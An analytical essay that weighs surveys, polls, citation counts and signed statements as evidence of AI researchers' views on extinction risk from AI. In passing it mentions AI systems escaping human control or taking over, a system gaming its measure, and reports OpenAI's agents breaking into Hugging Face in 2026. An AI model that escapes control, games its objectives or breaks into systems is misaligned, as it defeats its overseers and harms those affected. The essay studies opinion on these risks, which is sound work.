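In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues, who study forecasting, reported the largest known framing effect in this area. Their experiment surveyed college graduates who were not experts in AI. Some first saw the odds of a few unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then had to state the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who were asked in a different way. A drop of that size would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

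People who answer in percentages tend to think in whole numbers, and 1% or 2% already feels to them like "very unlikely". If they have just read about lightning, they start from 1 in 300,000 and consider whether extinction is more likely than that. In both cases, their answers shift towards the number they started from. The experiment changed the examples and the answer format together, so it cannot show which mattered more, and it gives no reason to think either answer was correct.

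If the same thing happened with AI researchers, ESPAI's median would mean very little. Grace doubts that it did. She argues that someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 20% or 50%, which are very unlikely to be attempts to write a tiny number. AI Impacts adds that Grace knows of only one study that has found the effect.

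Her first argument addresses only rounding, which would be the problem if people had a definite tiny number in mind and no good way to enter it. But the experiment suggests that many people have no definite number in mind, so they construct one from whatever is in the question. Someone like that could easily answer 5% one day and 1 in a million the next, and be sincere both times.

Her second argument is better. If the lightning example pushed the five lowest answers among the nine researchers down to almost nothing but left 10, 20, 40 and 65% alone, the median would drop from 5% to almost zero. The mean would only drop from 16% to 15%, and the share of people giving at least 10% would not change. So if technical people with firm opinions resist the effect and the rest do not, the headline median is the least reliable number in the survey, and the share who gave at least 10%, which was 38%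 to 51%, is a safer guide.

AI Impacts could easily test this by giving some respondents the 1-in-X version, since it already assigns wordings at random.

### Who did not answer

About 85% of the people who received the survey did not take it, so non-response bias could have exaggerated the field's concern. A useful check is to calculate how much higher the response rate among worried researchers would have to be than among everyone else to explain the reported level of concern.

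Suppose only 20% of AI researchers would give a probability of 5% or more. Out of every 1,000 people invited, 200 are then worried in this sense and 800 are not. At a 15% response rate, 150 people reply. For the median to reach 5%, at least 75 of the replies must come from the worried group. That would mean 37.5% of the worried reply, compared with 9.4% of the others, so the worried would have to reply four times as often. In fact, 58% of respondents gave 5% or more on the question about overall impact, which would require the worried to reply about five and a half times as often.

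A ratio of four seems very unlikely given that the invitation did not mention risk. The team compared public details of 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. The largest difference was that people working in industry were 61% as common among those who had answered as among those who had not, a ratio of about 1.6. Women were 66% as common and people in Asia 84%. The team could not look up how worried the non-respondents were, but these differences give an idea of how large such gaps tend to be.

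But even a ratio of 1.6 would matter. If worried researchers had answered 1.6 times as often as the others, the true share giving 5% or more would be about 46%, not 58%, and the field's real median would be somewhat below 5%. A 2019 survey gives some independent support for a lower figure. Another team, which also included Dafoe, asked researchers from NeurIPS and ICML the question about overall impact. About 20% replied, and their median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues. The survey with the 5% median is therefore good evidence that concern is common among AI researchers, but it doesn't reliably show that the typical figure is 5% rather than 2% or 3%.

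Dietterich left the survey because of what he saw in it, which suggests another possible source of bias. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 closed it without answering anything. If all 492 were put off by the questions and would have given less than 5%, the share giving 5% or more would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall to just under 5%. This assumption is very pessimistic, because people could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who started answering, 95% reached the end.

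AI Impacts concedes that people who work on AI safety were probably keener than others to take part. Bengio and Nanda are in the preprint's list of participants who agreed to be named. But there are too few such people to determine the overall result in a sample of 2,778, and the median estimate was still 5% among respondents who said they had hardly thought about the subject. In 2022 Grace also tried invitations with different logos, including MIRI's, and found no clear effect on who replied, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

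Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face (and not the Melanie Mitchell who argued with Russell), had a different suspicion. She ignored the invitation because she does not answer strangers who ask her to do more work, and she thought the survey would mostly reach junior people with emptier inboxes. She was right about who replies. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. But they held much the same opinions as the others:

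| Group | Gave at least 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 20 years in their current field | 48.0% |

The longest-serving researchers are somewhat less worried, but nearly half of them still gave 5% or more. Surveying more of them would have changed the result by a few points at most. Mitchell's other complaint, that the team left out the main conferences on AI ethics, is harder to check. People who publish there often share Gebru's view that talk of extinction is a distraction, so including them might have lowered the figures, though those conferences are much smaller than NeurIPS.

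Some critics distrust the survey because of its funding. Its funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that people were reconsidering whether this movement should set the agenda for AI. Grace answered that she could probably "denounce EA or something", but pointed out that she had written one of the best pieces against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct. She added on her own site that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on payments to reduce bias and then introduce bias to please the survey's funders.

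Funders probably influenced which questions seemed worth asking, but it is much harder to see how they could have influenced the answers. The team registered its analysis in advance and put the anonymised responses online, so anyone who suspects manipulation can repeat the calculations.

Even if every researcher who ignored the survey thought the danger was zero, about 1,560 people with recent papers at leading AI venues still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The concern therefore extends beyond a few famous names such as Hinton and Bengio.

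Other surveys with different questions also find a divided field. Grace and colleagues cite one from 2022 that asked researchers in computational linguistics, Bender's field, whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Thirty-six per cent agreed, though only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target group replied. In 2023 another team asked 216 computer science professors where we would end up with AI, and 72% were optimistic and 17% pessimistic. This does not conflict with the other results, because an optimist can still see a 5% chance of disaster, as many of ESPAI's optimists did. A 2025 survey from University College London reached more AI researchers than ESPAI, but its response rate was only 4%.

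### A poll of safety leaders

In February 2026 the organisers of a small summit for people who lead work on AI safety and other existential risks asked expected attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people allowed the organisers to publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

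This is five times ESPAI's usual median, but the summit's question covered every cause of extinction, so somebody worried about nuclear war or an engineered plague would have given a higher answer. The question also came more than two years later, when the attendees' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

The biggest difference is who answered, and the organisers warned that the group was self-selected. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen people who already shared much of their outlook and sent them essays by prominent members of the same circle to read beforehand. The organisers replied that many had probably answered before reading the essays. Either way, the poll is evidence of what safety leaders believe but very little evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, so quoting the 25% as "what experts think" repeats Etzioni's mistake in the opposite direction.

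Several attendees also objected to treating extinction and disempowerment as one outcome. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose control, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another thought full extinction would be "fairly hard" to bring about. So even the people most worried about AI are not always predicting that everyone will die when they give a high number.

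The poll can be used to check whether safety researchers were heavily overrepresented in ESPAI, as some critics suspect. The lowest of the poll's 59 answers was 5%, while 42% of ESPAI respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%. If safety researchers had been overrepresented to that degree, ESPAI should contain far fewer answers that low.

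## Surveys that ask researchers what worries them and what should be done

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and about 3% named existential risk. The team's paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), concludes from the answers that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and worry about how people use it.

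The team took its sample from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It looked at work posted in four AI categories between January 2020 and February 2024, found 165,226 authors, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. It analysed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 included an answer to the question about worries. Respondents worked in 92 countries, and 77% were at universities or research organisations. They were a broader group than ESPAI's respondents because they included scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, though three-quarters said their job mostly involved AI.

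### What they wrote

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Existential risk (16th of about 50) | 3.4% |

"Malicious use" means deliberate harm, and "misuse" covers incorrect or inappropriate use. Together with overuse and uncritical use, they made up nearly a quarter of the answers. All four concern what people do with AI after it leaves the laboratory. Few respondents described a particular misuse, so it is hard to tell whether they had spam or biological weapons in mind. One respondent who feared "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" added that superintelligent machines were not the problem.

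More researchers named hype than existential risk. Another 5.4% worried most that non-experts misunderstand AI. One of them complained that people fail to see it as "a fancy description of various statistical methods". *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's original report from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, meaning they attribute people's doubts about a technology to a lack of knowledge. But in 1.6% of the answers, researchers questioned whether the experts understand AI either.

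Researchers' worries varied with their views on AGI. About half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest chose neither. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment and 2% named hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who did not. The survey did not define AGI, so respondents may have had different machines in mind, but the pattern is what one would expect if the dispute is largely about step 1 of the argument. The responses also fit awkwardly with the "normal technology" reading. Somebody who expects AGI in 2124 could still call today's AI normal, but the label is odd for the opinion of a field in which half expect machines to match people eventually.

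### A small share and a 5% risk

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* is subtitled "Our survey suggests not". She was a member of the UCL team and sorted most of the answers. But the survey asked what worried people *most*, and a person can be concerned about a danger without ranking it first.

A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5%, ESPAI's usual median, and still give "misinformation" as their greatest worry, because misinformation is already here. Similarly, most American car owners, if asked for their greatest worry about their car, would probably mention repair bills or the price of fuel, since a repair bill is nearly certain and will arrive soon. Very few would say that they might die in it, though about one American in a hundred dies in a road accident.

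ESPAI's respondents seem to have thought this way. When the survey asked how much concern each of several scenarios deserved, false information such as deepfakes ranked highest, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. The same respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Researchers can also be optimistic about AI and still worry about it. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% thought the risks greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and two co-authors, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

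How many researchers say AI could cause a catastrophe depends heavily on whether the question raises the subject. In the 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, about ten times the share of researchers who brought up existential risk unprompted two years later. The two groups were different, and a catastrophe on that scale need not mean extinction, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap. More likely, many researchers will agree that disaster is possible if asked, but otherwise think about something else.

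News reports missed this distinction. Improve the News' *Survey* reported in its headline that 36% of researchers feared a "nuclear level" catastrophe, but they had only agreed that one was plausible. People can believe a disaster is possible without fearing it.

So a 3% share and a 5% median are logically compatible, but still in some tension. Five per cent of eight billion people is 400 million, so a researcher who ranked dangers by probability multiplied by deaths would put even a 5% chance of extinction above nearly everything else in the table. Few researchers seem to rank dangers this way. Some may think the risk too distant to worry about today, and some would discount any harm that nobody can yet observe. Others may never have held the 5% very firmly, as the experiment with lightning odds suggests. The UCL result is poor evidence of how likely researchers think extinction is, but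 it does suggest that most of them don't dwell on it.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticize ESPAI for treating researchers as people with privileged access to the future and asking them for forecasts. They think this hides the variety and uncertainty in the field. That is a reasonable objection to reading the 5% as a measurement of the danger. But ESPAI's answers varied enormously, and an open question that allows only one worry leaves out any others the respondent would have listed.

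### Adding up the categories

The 3% also depends on where the team drew the boundaries between categories. The extinction argument concerns AI systems that escape human control, and answers about that could go under at least five headings:

| Category | Share | An answer the team put there |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing that it is aligned with our interests |
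| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI takes over and humans die out |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI." |
| Safety | 1.6% | AGI is approaching and we are not ready |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | AI gains agency and generality until humans lose their power |

Together they make up 12.0%, slightly more than the 10.6% for malicious use, the largest single category. Counted this way, worries about advanced AI and its control rise from sixteenth place to roughly first.

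The true figure is probably a little lower, because the team could give one answer up to three codes. An answer saying that misaligned AGI would wipe us out might therefore appear in three rows of the table. In the extreme case, every answer in the other four rows would also count under alignment and control, and the total would be only 4.0%. The team's figures suggest much less overlap. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers carried at least one of those codes. If the five categories here overlap to the same degree, they cover about 11% of answers.

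A fair comparison merges the categories on both sides. The four kinds of use, taken together, are still more than twice as common as the five kinds of worry about advanced AI. Some of the 11% also had nothing like extinction in mind. The researcher who found AGI "the most interesting one" may not have been frightened at all, and the team's definition of disempowerment includes a loss of meaning when machines do people's work, a harm that people would survive.

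The figures can also undercount fears of extinction. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus and kill everybody would probably be counted under malicious use, although Bengio's 20% for catastrophe includes such an event. So neither 3% nor 12% is the share of researchers whose greatest worry is extinction. Karanam partly concedes this, writing that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. She takes this as a sign that the language of existential risk has spread beyond Silicon Valley.

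The sorting relied heavily on one person's judgement. The team first tried a computer program that groups texts by topic, but gave up on it. One researcher then sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 codes, and after discussion the team settled on 51 for the whole set. Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The team's description of its method includes no measure of how often a second reader would have chosen the same codes. This hardly matters for "jobs" or "privacy", but "existential risk", "safety" and "advanced AI" overlap, so a different coder could easily have changed the 3.4% figure by a percentage point or more.

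### Who replied

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts all 7,595 people who began the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, 4.3% of those invited, compared with ESPAI's 15%. They did not pay respondents, sent two reminders, and offered the survey only in English.

AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, made too much of this. It objected that the response rate was low, that the team had made no visible attempt to measure non-response bias, that the choice of people to contact was unexplained, and that 20% of the completed surveys were excluded. The 2026 paper answers the last two objections reasonably well. It explains where the names came from, and that the team kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box, which left 4,260 of 5,318. The first two objections still stand, and the UCL team assumes some self-selection.

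Self-selection is unlikely to have produced the main result, however. If 10% of AI researchers would have named existential risk, they would have had to reply less than a third as often as their colleagues to make up only 3.4% of the answers. People who fear that AI will kill everyone are, if anything, more likely than others to answer a survey about what worries them.

The result may well be out of date, because the survey closed in July 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Karanam found that industry researchers named existential risk about as often as academics did, which is weak evidence against the idea that companies spread the warning to sell products. But "industry" includes every firm whose staff post AI papers. The few companies that train the largest models would make up a small part of it, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion at those companies,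 where Coxon and Hubinger heard so much fear.

### What researchers want done

Support for work on safety was growing before ChatGPT. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 69% of respondents said that society should give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. Respondents could hold this view without worrying about extinction, for example because they wanted self-driving cars to be safer.

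Support for government action was weaker, with only 41% of the computational linguists surveyed in 2022 saying the technology should be regulated. Improve the News used the same survey to set out an argument for a pause, reasoning that a third of researchers had warned of a major catastrophe. The researchers themselves had not drawn that conclusion. Some of those who thought a catastrophe plausible may have doubted that regulators would prevent one, and others presumably thought a catastrophe very unlikely, even if plausible. Opinion may have changed since then, or may differ outside that field. A later Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, found that experts and the public both wanted more regulation.

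Several questions in the UCL survey were about how researchers think AI should be governed, though none was about a pause. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that those who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. A majority thought the technology industry has too much say over research priorities. On both points, these majorities agree with Bengio, and with Gebru, who rejects the extinction warning.

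Most also wanted advanced models to be open source, which puts them at odds with many of the people who warn of extinction. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. Someone who expected such a model to try to escape human control would probably not want its weights published. The team did not define "open source", so some respondents may have meant only the program code. Even so, the answer is consistent with a field that worries more about powerful companies than about powerful machines.

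Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely both to want AI developed as quickly as possible and to name existential risk. Expecting AGI seems to give some people a reason to hurry and others a reason to be afraid.

O’Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 77% prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI, while 23% prioritized the reverse. The choice may have been easy, since 76% also thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

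In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers, some of them at the companies with the most advanced models, for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. This is Good's idea of a machine that designs its successor, which companies were by then planning to build. The result can't be compared directly with UCL's 3%, because the interviewers chose their subjects and were there to discuss that topic. The interviews show that most of a small, eminent group takes the danger seriously, but not how common that view is among the hundred thousand people the UCL team emailed.

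In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced models. According to Sandle, the survey suggests that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. ESPAI had already shown that in 2023, but only about a third of its respondents then preferred slower progress, so majority support for slowing or stopping development would be new. The break-outs of July and the public alarm of September would be an obvious explanation for such a change.

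The headline figure alone is not enough to establish that change, because it does not show whom the organisers invited, how they worded the options or how many people replied. If only 30% of researchers favoured a slowdown, they would have to reply about 2.3 times as often as the rest to make up half of the answers. A gap that large would be surprising after a neutral invitation, since the largest that AI Impacts found between groups in its own survey was a factor of about 1.6, but it would not be at all surprising if researchers were invited to a survey on whether to stop AI.

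"Slowing or stopping" also combines two policies, and even people who are worried disagree about which to choose. Amodei would slow development, and Coxon might stop it for a while. Both would count towards the majority, as would a researcher who did not fear extinction but wanted workers to have more time to find other jobs.

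## Citation counts and signatures as evidence of expert opinion

A survey counts Geoffrey Hinton's answer the same as a second-year doctoral student's. People who warn of extinction often think the most eminent researchers should count for more, so they point to citation counts and lists of famous signatures. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, do both in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards superintelligence. They write that there is "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Their evidence includes a statement signed by hundreds of "luminaries" and Bengio's 20% estimate, and they introduce Bengio as the most cited living scientist. They also cite ESPAI's finding that 38% of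 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance; the other 62% gave them less.

### What a million citations measure

The description of Bengio is accurate, at least by Google Scholar's count. In October 2025 he became the first living scientist to pass one million citations there, according to Mila's *AI Researcher Yoshua Bengio Becomes First Living Scientist to Reach 1 Million* (2025).

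Hinton and LeCun are easiest to compare in OpenAlex, a database that leaves out many of the theses and books that Google Scholar includes. Profalytics' *Geoffrey E. Hinton* lists about 448,000 OpenAlex citations, and its *Yann LeCun*, which runs to 2026, lists about 249,000. The site estimates that Google Scholar's totals are usually 1.5 to 3 times higher, which would put Hinton between 670,000 and 1.3 million and LeCun between 370,000 and 750,000. So of these three men, the two who warn of extinction probably have more citations than the one who doesn't.

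Who ranks as the most-cited scientist depends partly on the database. ResearchBoard's *Find scientists by name, topic, country, field or university*, which also uses OpenAlex, puts Douglas Altman first on its all-time list. Altman was a medical statistician who died in 2018, so Bengio may still be the most-cited living scientist.

The same site lists the scientists who gained the most citations since the previous day. Bengio came third on one such list, with 1,878. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, psychologists who wrote a popular guide to finding themes in interviews and other texts, were ahead of him with about 3,000 each. Thousands of researchers cite them because they use their method. Those citations are very good evidence that the method is useful, but not evidence of whether Braun and Clarke can predict the future of psychology.

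Citations also depend on how many people work in a field and how much they publish. Semafor's *AI ‘Godfather’ hits record 1 million citations on Google Scholar* (2025) notes that one of Bengio's papers, which introduced a way of generating realistic images, has 105,000 citations, while Einstein's 1915 paper on general relativity has 11,000. That does not make Bengio's paper ten times as important. The paper has eight authors, and Google Scholar credits each of them with all 105,000 citations.

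Another of Bengio's most-cited papers is a *Nature* review of deep learning that he wrote with Hinton and LeCun. Each citation of it adds two to the citation total of those who warn and one to the total of those who don't, although the paper has nothing to do with extinction.

In Scientific American's *‘Godfather of AI’ Breaks Major Science Research Record*, Alberto Martín Martín, an information scientist at the University of Granada, calls raw citation counts "crude metrics" and says some less scrupulous researchers have learned to manipulate them. He does not suspect Bengio of this and calls his record outstanding. Bengio says he pays as little attention as possible to his own count, because researchers who chase citations stop doing good science. Bengio's worry resembles step 2 of the extinction argument, in which a system learns to score well on a measure at the expense of the measure's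 purpose.

The strongest reason not to treat citation counts as evidence about extinction is that the ranking predates the warnings. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist with the most recent citations per day* (2018) listed Bengio, Hinton and LeCun, in that order, as the top three in September 2018. At that time Bengio was still playing down his colleagues' fears, and Hinton thought that machines smarter than people were decades away. Anybody who followed the most-cited researchers would have concluded in 2018 that there was little to worry about, and five years later that there was a lot, though the order of the names had not changed. Bengio and Hinton had changed their reading of language models, and their reasons for doing so are better evidence of whether they are right than their citation counts.

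### Counting citations and counting people

Suppose a field has 100 researchers. Two have a million citations each and the other 98 have 5,000 each, so the two hold about 80% of the field's 2,490,000 citations. If those two warn of extinction and everyone else disagrees, somebody can truthfully say that researchers with about 80% of the field's citations support the warning, even though 98% of its researchers reject it.

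Real opinion is far less lopsided than this, according to the surveys. But the example shows how the camp with the most famous members can still be a minority. Critics of the warnings could use the same trick if the two famous researchers were LeCun and Jordan.

Giving more weight to highly cited researchers would make sense if their opinions reliably differed from those of other researchers, because they might then know something the others had missed. The 2012–13 poll that Dafoe and Russell cited is one test. It covered the 100 most-cited AI researchers, members of the Greek association for AI, and attendees of two sets of conferences. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked all of them to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% among five outcomes, as ESPAI later did.

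| Group | Replies | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence and its risks | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 6% |

The most-cited researchers were much less worried than the conference-goers, and hardly differed from the Greek researchers, most of whom were not famous. With only 29 and 26 replies, the difference between 8% and 6% is not meaningful. Being highly cited does not seem to have made researchers more or less worried. The worried groups differed from the others in having chosen to attend a conference about general intelligence, its risks or its philosophy.

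Müller and Bostrom describe the gap as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. That fits the philosophy conference, but not the most worried group, those who attended the conferences on general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that the vast majority of these attendees did technical work. They were, however, unusually committed to building general intelligence, which most of the field then regarded as a distant prospect.

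*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) tested citations more formally using the first ESPAI, from 2016, but only for answers about timing. It used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Researchers with a high citation count (one standard deviation above average, on a logarithmic scale) expected machines to outdo people at every task about 10% sooner. The margin of error ran from about 30% sooner to 17% later, so there may have been no effect. Longer-serving researchers expected the machines slightly later, but this result was equally weak.

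Forecasts varied far more with where respondents had studied than with how often they were cited. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave machines an even chance of reaching that level within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. If expertise drove these forecasts, one would expect a larger gap between highly cited researchers and beginners than between these two groups.

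The 2017 paper reports no such test for the question about extremely bad outcomes, but in the 2023 round, respondents with at least 10,000 citations were about as likely as everyone else to give such outcomes a chance of 5% or more. Together, these results undermine both camps' claim that the most-cited researchers are on their side, because as a group those researchers are neither more worried about extinction nor more confident that it won't happen.

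### Two of three Turing laureates

People who warn of extinction also say that two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award agree with them. That is true, but three people are a very small sample. If only a third of AI researchers shared the warning and the winners were picked from them at random, there would be a 26% chance that at least two of the three shared it. If half the field shared it, the chance would be 50%. Agreement from two winners is therefore unsurprising whether those who warn are a minority or a majority.

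Other laureates add a little evidence. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for developing reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Barto signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Sutton has argued that AI will eventually succeed humanity as the most capable form of intelligence, and that people should prepare for this rather than fear it. Critics of the warning can't simply count him on their side, because he accepts step 1 and expects something close to the first half of step 4, though he doesn't regard the outcome as a disaster.

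Judea Pearl won the Turing Award in 2011 for his work on reasoning about probability and causes. He has long complained that today's systems learn correlations without understanding causes, yet he has said that he sees no computational obstacle to AGI, and the prospect frightens him. His remarks support step 1 and show that he is worried, but they are not an estimate of the risk of extinction.

Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000, wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Bengio, Hinton and others. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* names human extinction as a possible result of unchecked AI development. Yao's award was for the theory of computation, so it is debatable whether he counts as a laureate in AI.

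Of these seven people, Hinton, Bengio, Barto and Yao have put their names to a text that treats extinction as a real possibility. LeCun and Sutton reject the alarm, and Pearl is worried, but his position is less clear. Four out of seven is 57%, compared with 67% for the 2018 winners alone. Without Yao, it is three out of six. The wider group still shows that the warning has serious support among the field's most honoured scientists, but that they disagree about it. It can't show much more, because a prize for past discoveries has the same weakness as a citation count.

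### Three statements and what their signers agreed to

Signatures are better evidence than citations in one respect, because people who sign a statement have at least expressed an opinion on its subject. The wording determines how much they have agreed to, and it differs a good deal among the three best-known statements.

| Statement | Who signed | Danger | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Hundreds of experts and public figures, including over 100 professors of AI | Extinction | Make reducing the risk a global priority |
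| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public | Several, from lost jobs to extinction | Ban superintelligence until two conditions are met |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies | Progress too fast to understand or control | Develop the tools for a slowdown |

The 2023 statement is the only one of the three that mentions extinction in its main sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and then places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the statement, hoped it would help experts speak openly about extreme risks.

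The sentence is short, which attracted many signers but committed them to very little. It contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. Someone who put the chance at 0.1% could sign in good conscience, because a 0.1% chance of eight billion deaths equates to eight million expected deaths, slightly more than the reported death toll of Covid-19. So could someone who expected extinction within ten years, or someone who feared only that terrorists would use AI to design a virus and thought talk of machines with their own goals was nonsense.

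The signers include both AI researchers and people from other fields. Besides Hinton, Bengio and Barto, the researchers include Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program. The philosopher Peter Singer and the musician Grimes also signed, but their signatures don't show what AI researchers think.

Signers of the 2025 statement endorse much more. According to Scher and colleagues, it calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The preamble mentions extinction only at the end of a list of concerns that includes economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties. A trade unionist worried about jobs could therefore sign without thinking about extinction. Scher and colleagues similarly write of their own treaty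 that people who are not concerned about misalignment may still support a halt. Appealing to people with different concerns is a sensible way to build a coalition, but it makes the coalition's size a poor measure of how many people fear misaligned machines.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) does not mention extinction. Its signers see a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", because the leading companies may be close to automating AI research. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, since no company or country wants to do so alone, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

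The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Anthropic, Anthropic's chief executive, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google. Their signatures are strong evidence that senior people in the field, and not only outsiders and nervous junior staff, worry about losing control of AI. But losing control is only the first half of step 4, and the statement leaves open whether anyone would die.

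Seventy-six of the 1,171 signers added comments, which show that people with quite different views signed the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and writes: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Laura Weidinger of Google writes that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people had better be intentional about how they introduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, but they do so to argue against the extinction warning. Christian Ryan of Anthropic uses the word "existential" to describe how important an American-supported effort is to the liberties of the free world and the prosperity of everyone. The other 1,095 signers left no comment, and their signatures alone don't show whether they fear extinction.

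### Why signatures give no percentage

If the names are genuine and people meant what they signed, a list of signatures gives a lower bound on the number of supporters. At least 1,171 employees of frontier companies accepted the text of *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. The true number is presumably higher, because some people never saw the statement, some dislike signing things, and some may have feared for their jobs.

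Calculating the percentage who signed requires knowing how many people had the chance to sign. If 3,000 employees seriously considered signing, 39% did. If 12,000 considered it, about 10% did, but even that would not mean that 90% disagreed, because a petition, unlike a survey, does not record disagreement.

Signatures can greatly understate support. Suppose that 500 of the people who signed the 2023 statement were AI researchers. The UCL team counted 165,226 people who had written recent AI papers, so the signers would make up 0.3% of them. Yet in the ESPAI survey later that year, 58% of respondents, almost 200 times that share, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

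Signature counts can also support both sides. In July 2023 BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, published an open letter, signed by more than 1,300 people, that called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. That letter and the extinction statement each showed that hundreds of informed people held a certain opinion, but not which opinion was more common. Comparing the totals would mostly show how many people each organisation could reach.

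Scher and colleagues are wrong to use signatures as evidence of broad consensus, but their conclusion is partly right because most ESPAI respondents see at least a small chance of disaster. This limited consensus falls well short of agreement on a treaty that would stop AI development for decades.

### Who writes papers with whom

Researchers' choices of co-authors are also evidence of divisions in their field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration between researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics, which deals with matters such as bias, fairness and accountability. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model then judged relevant.

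They next built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

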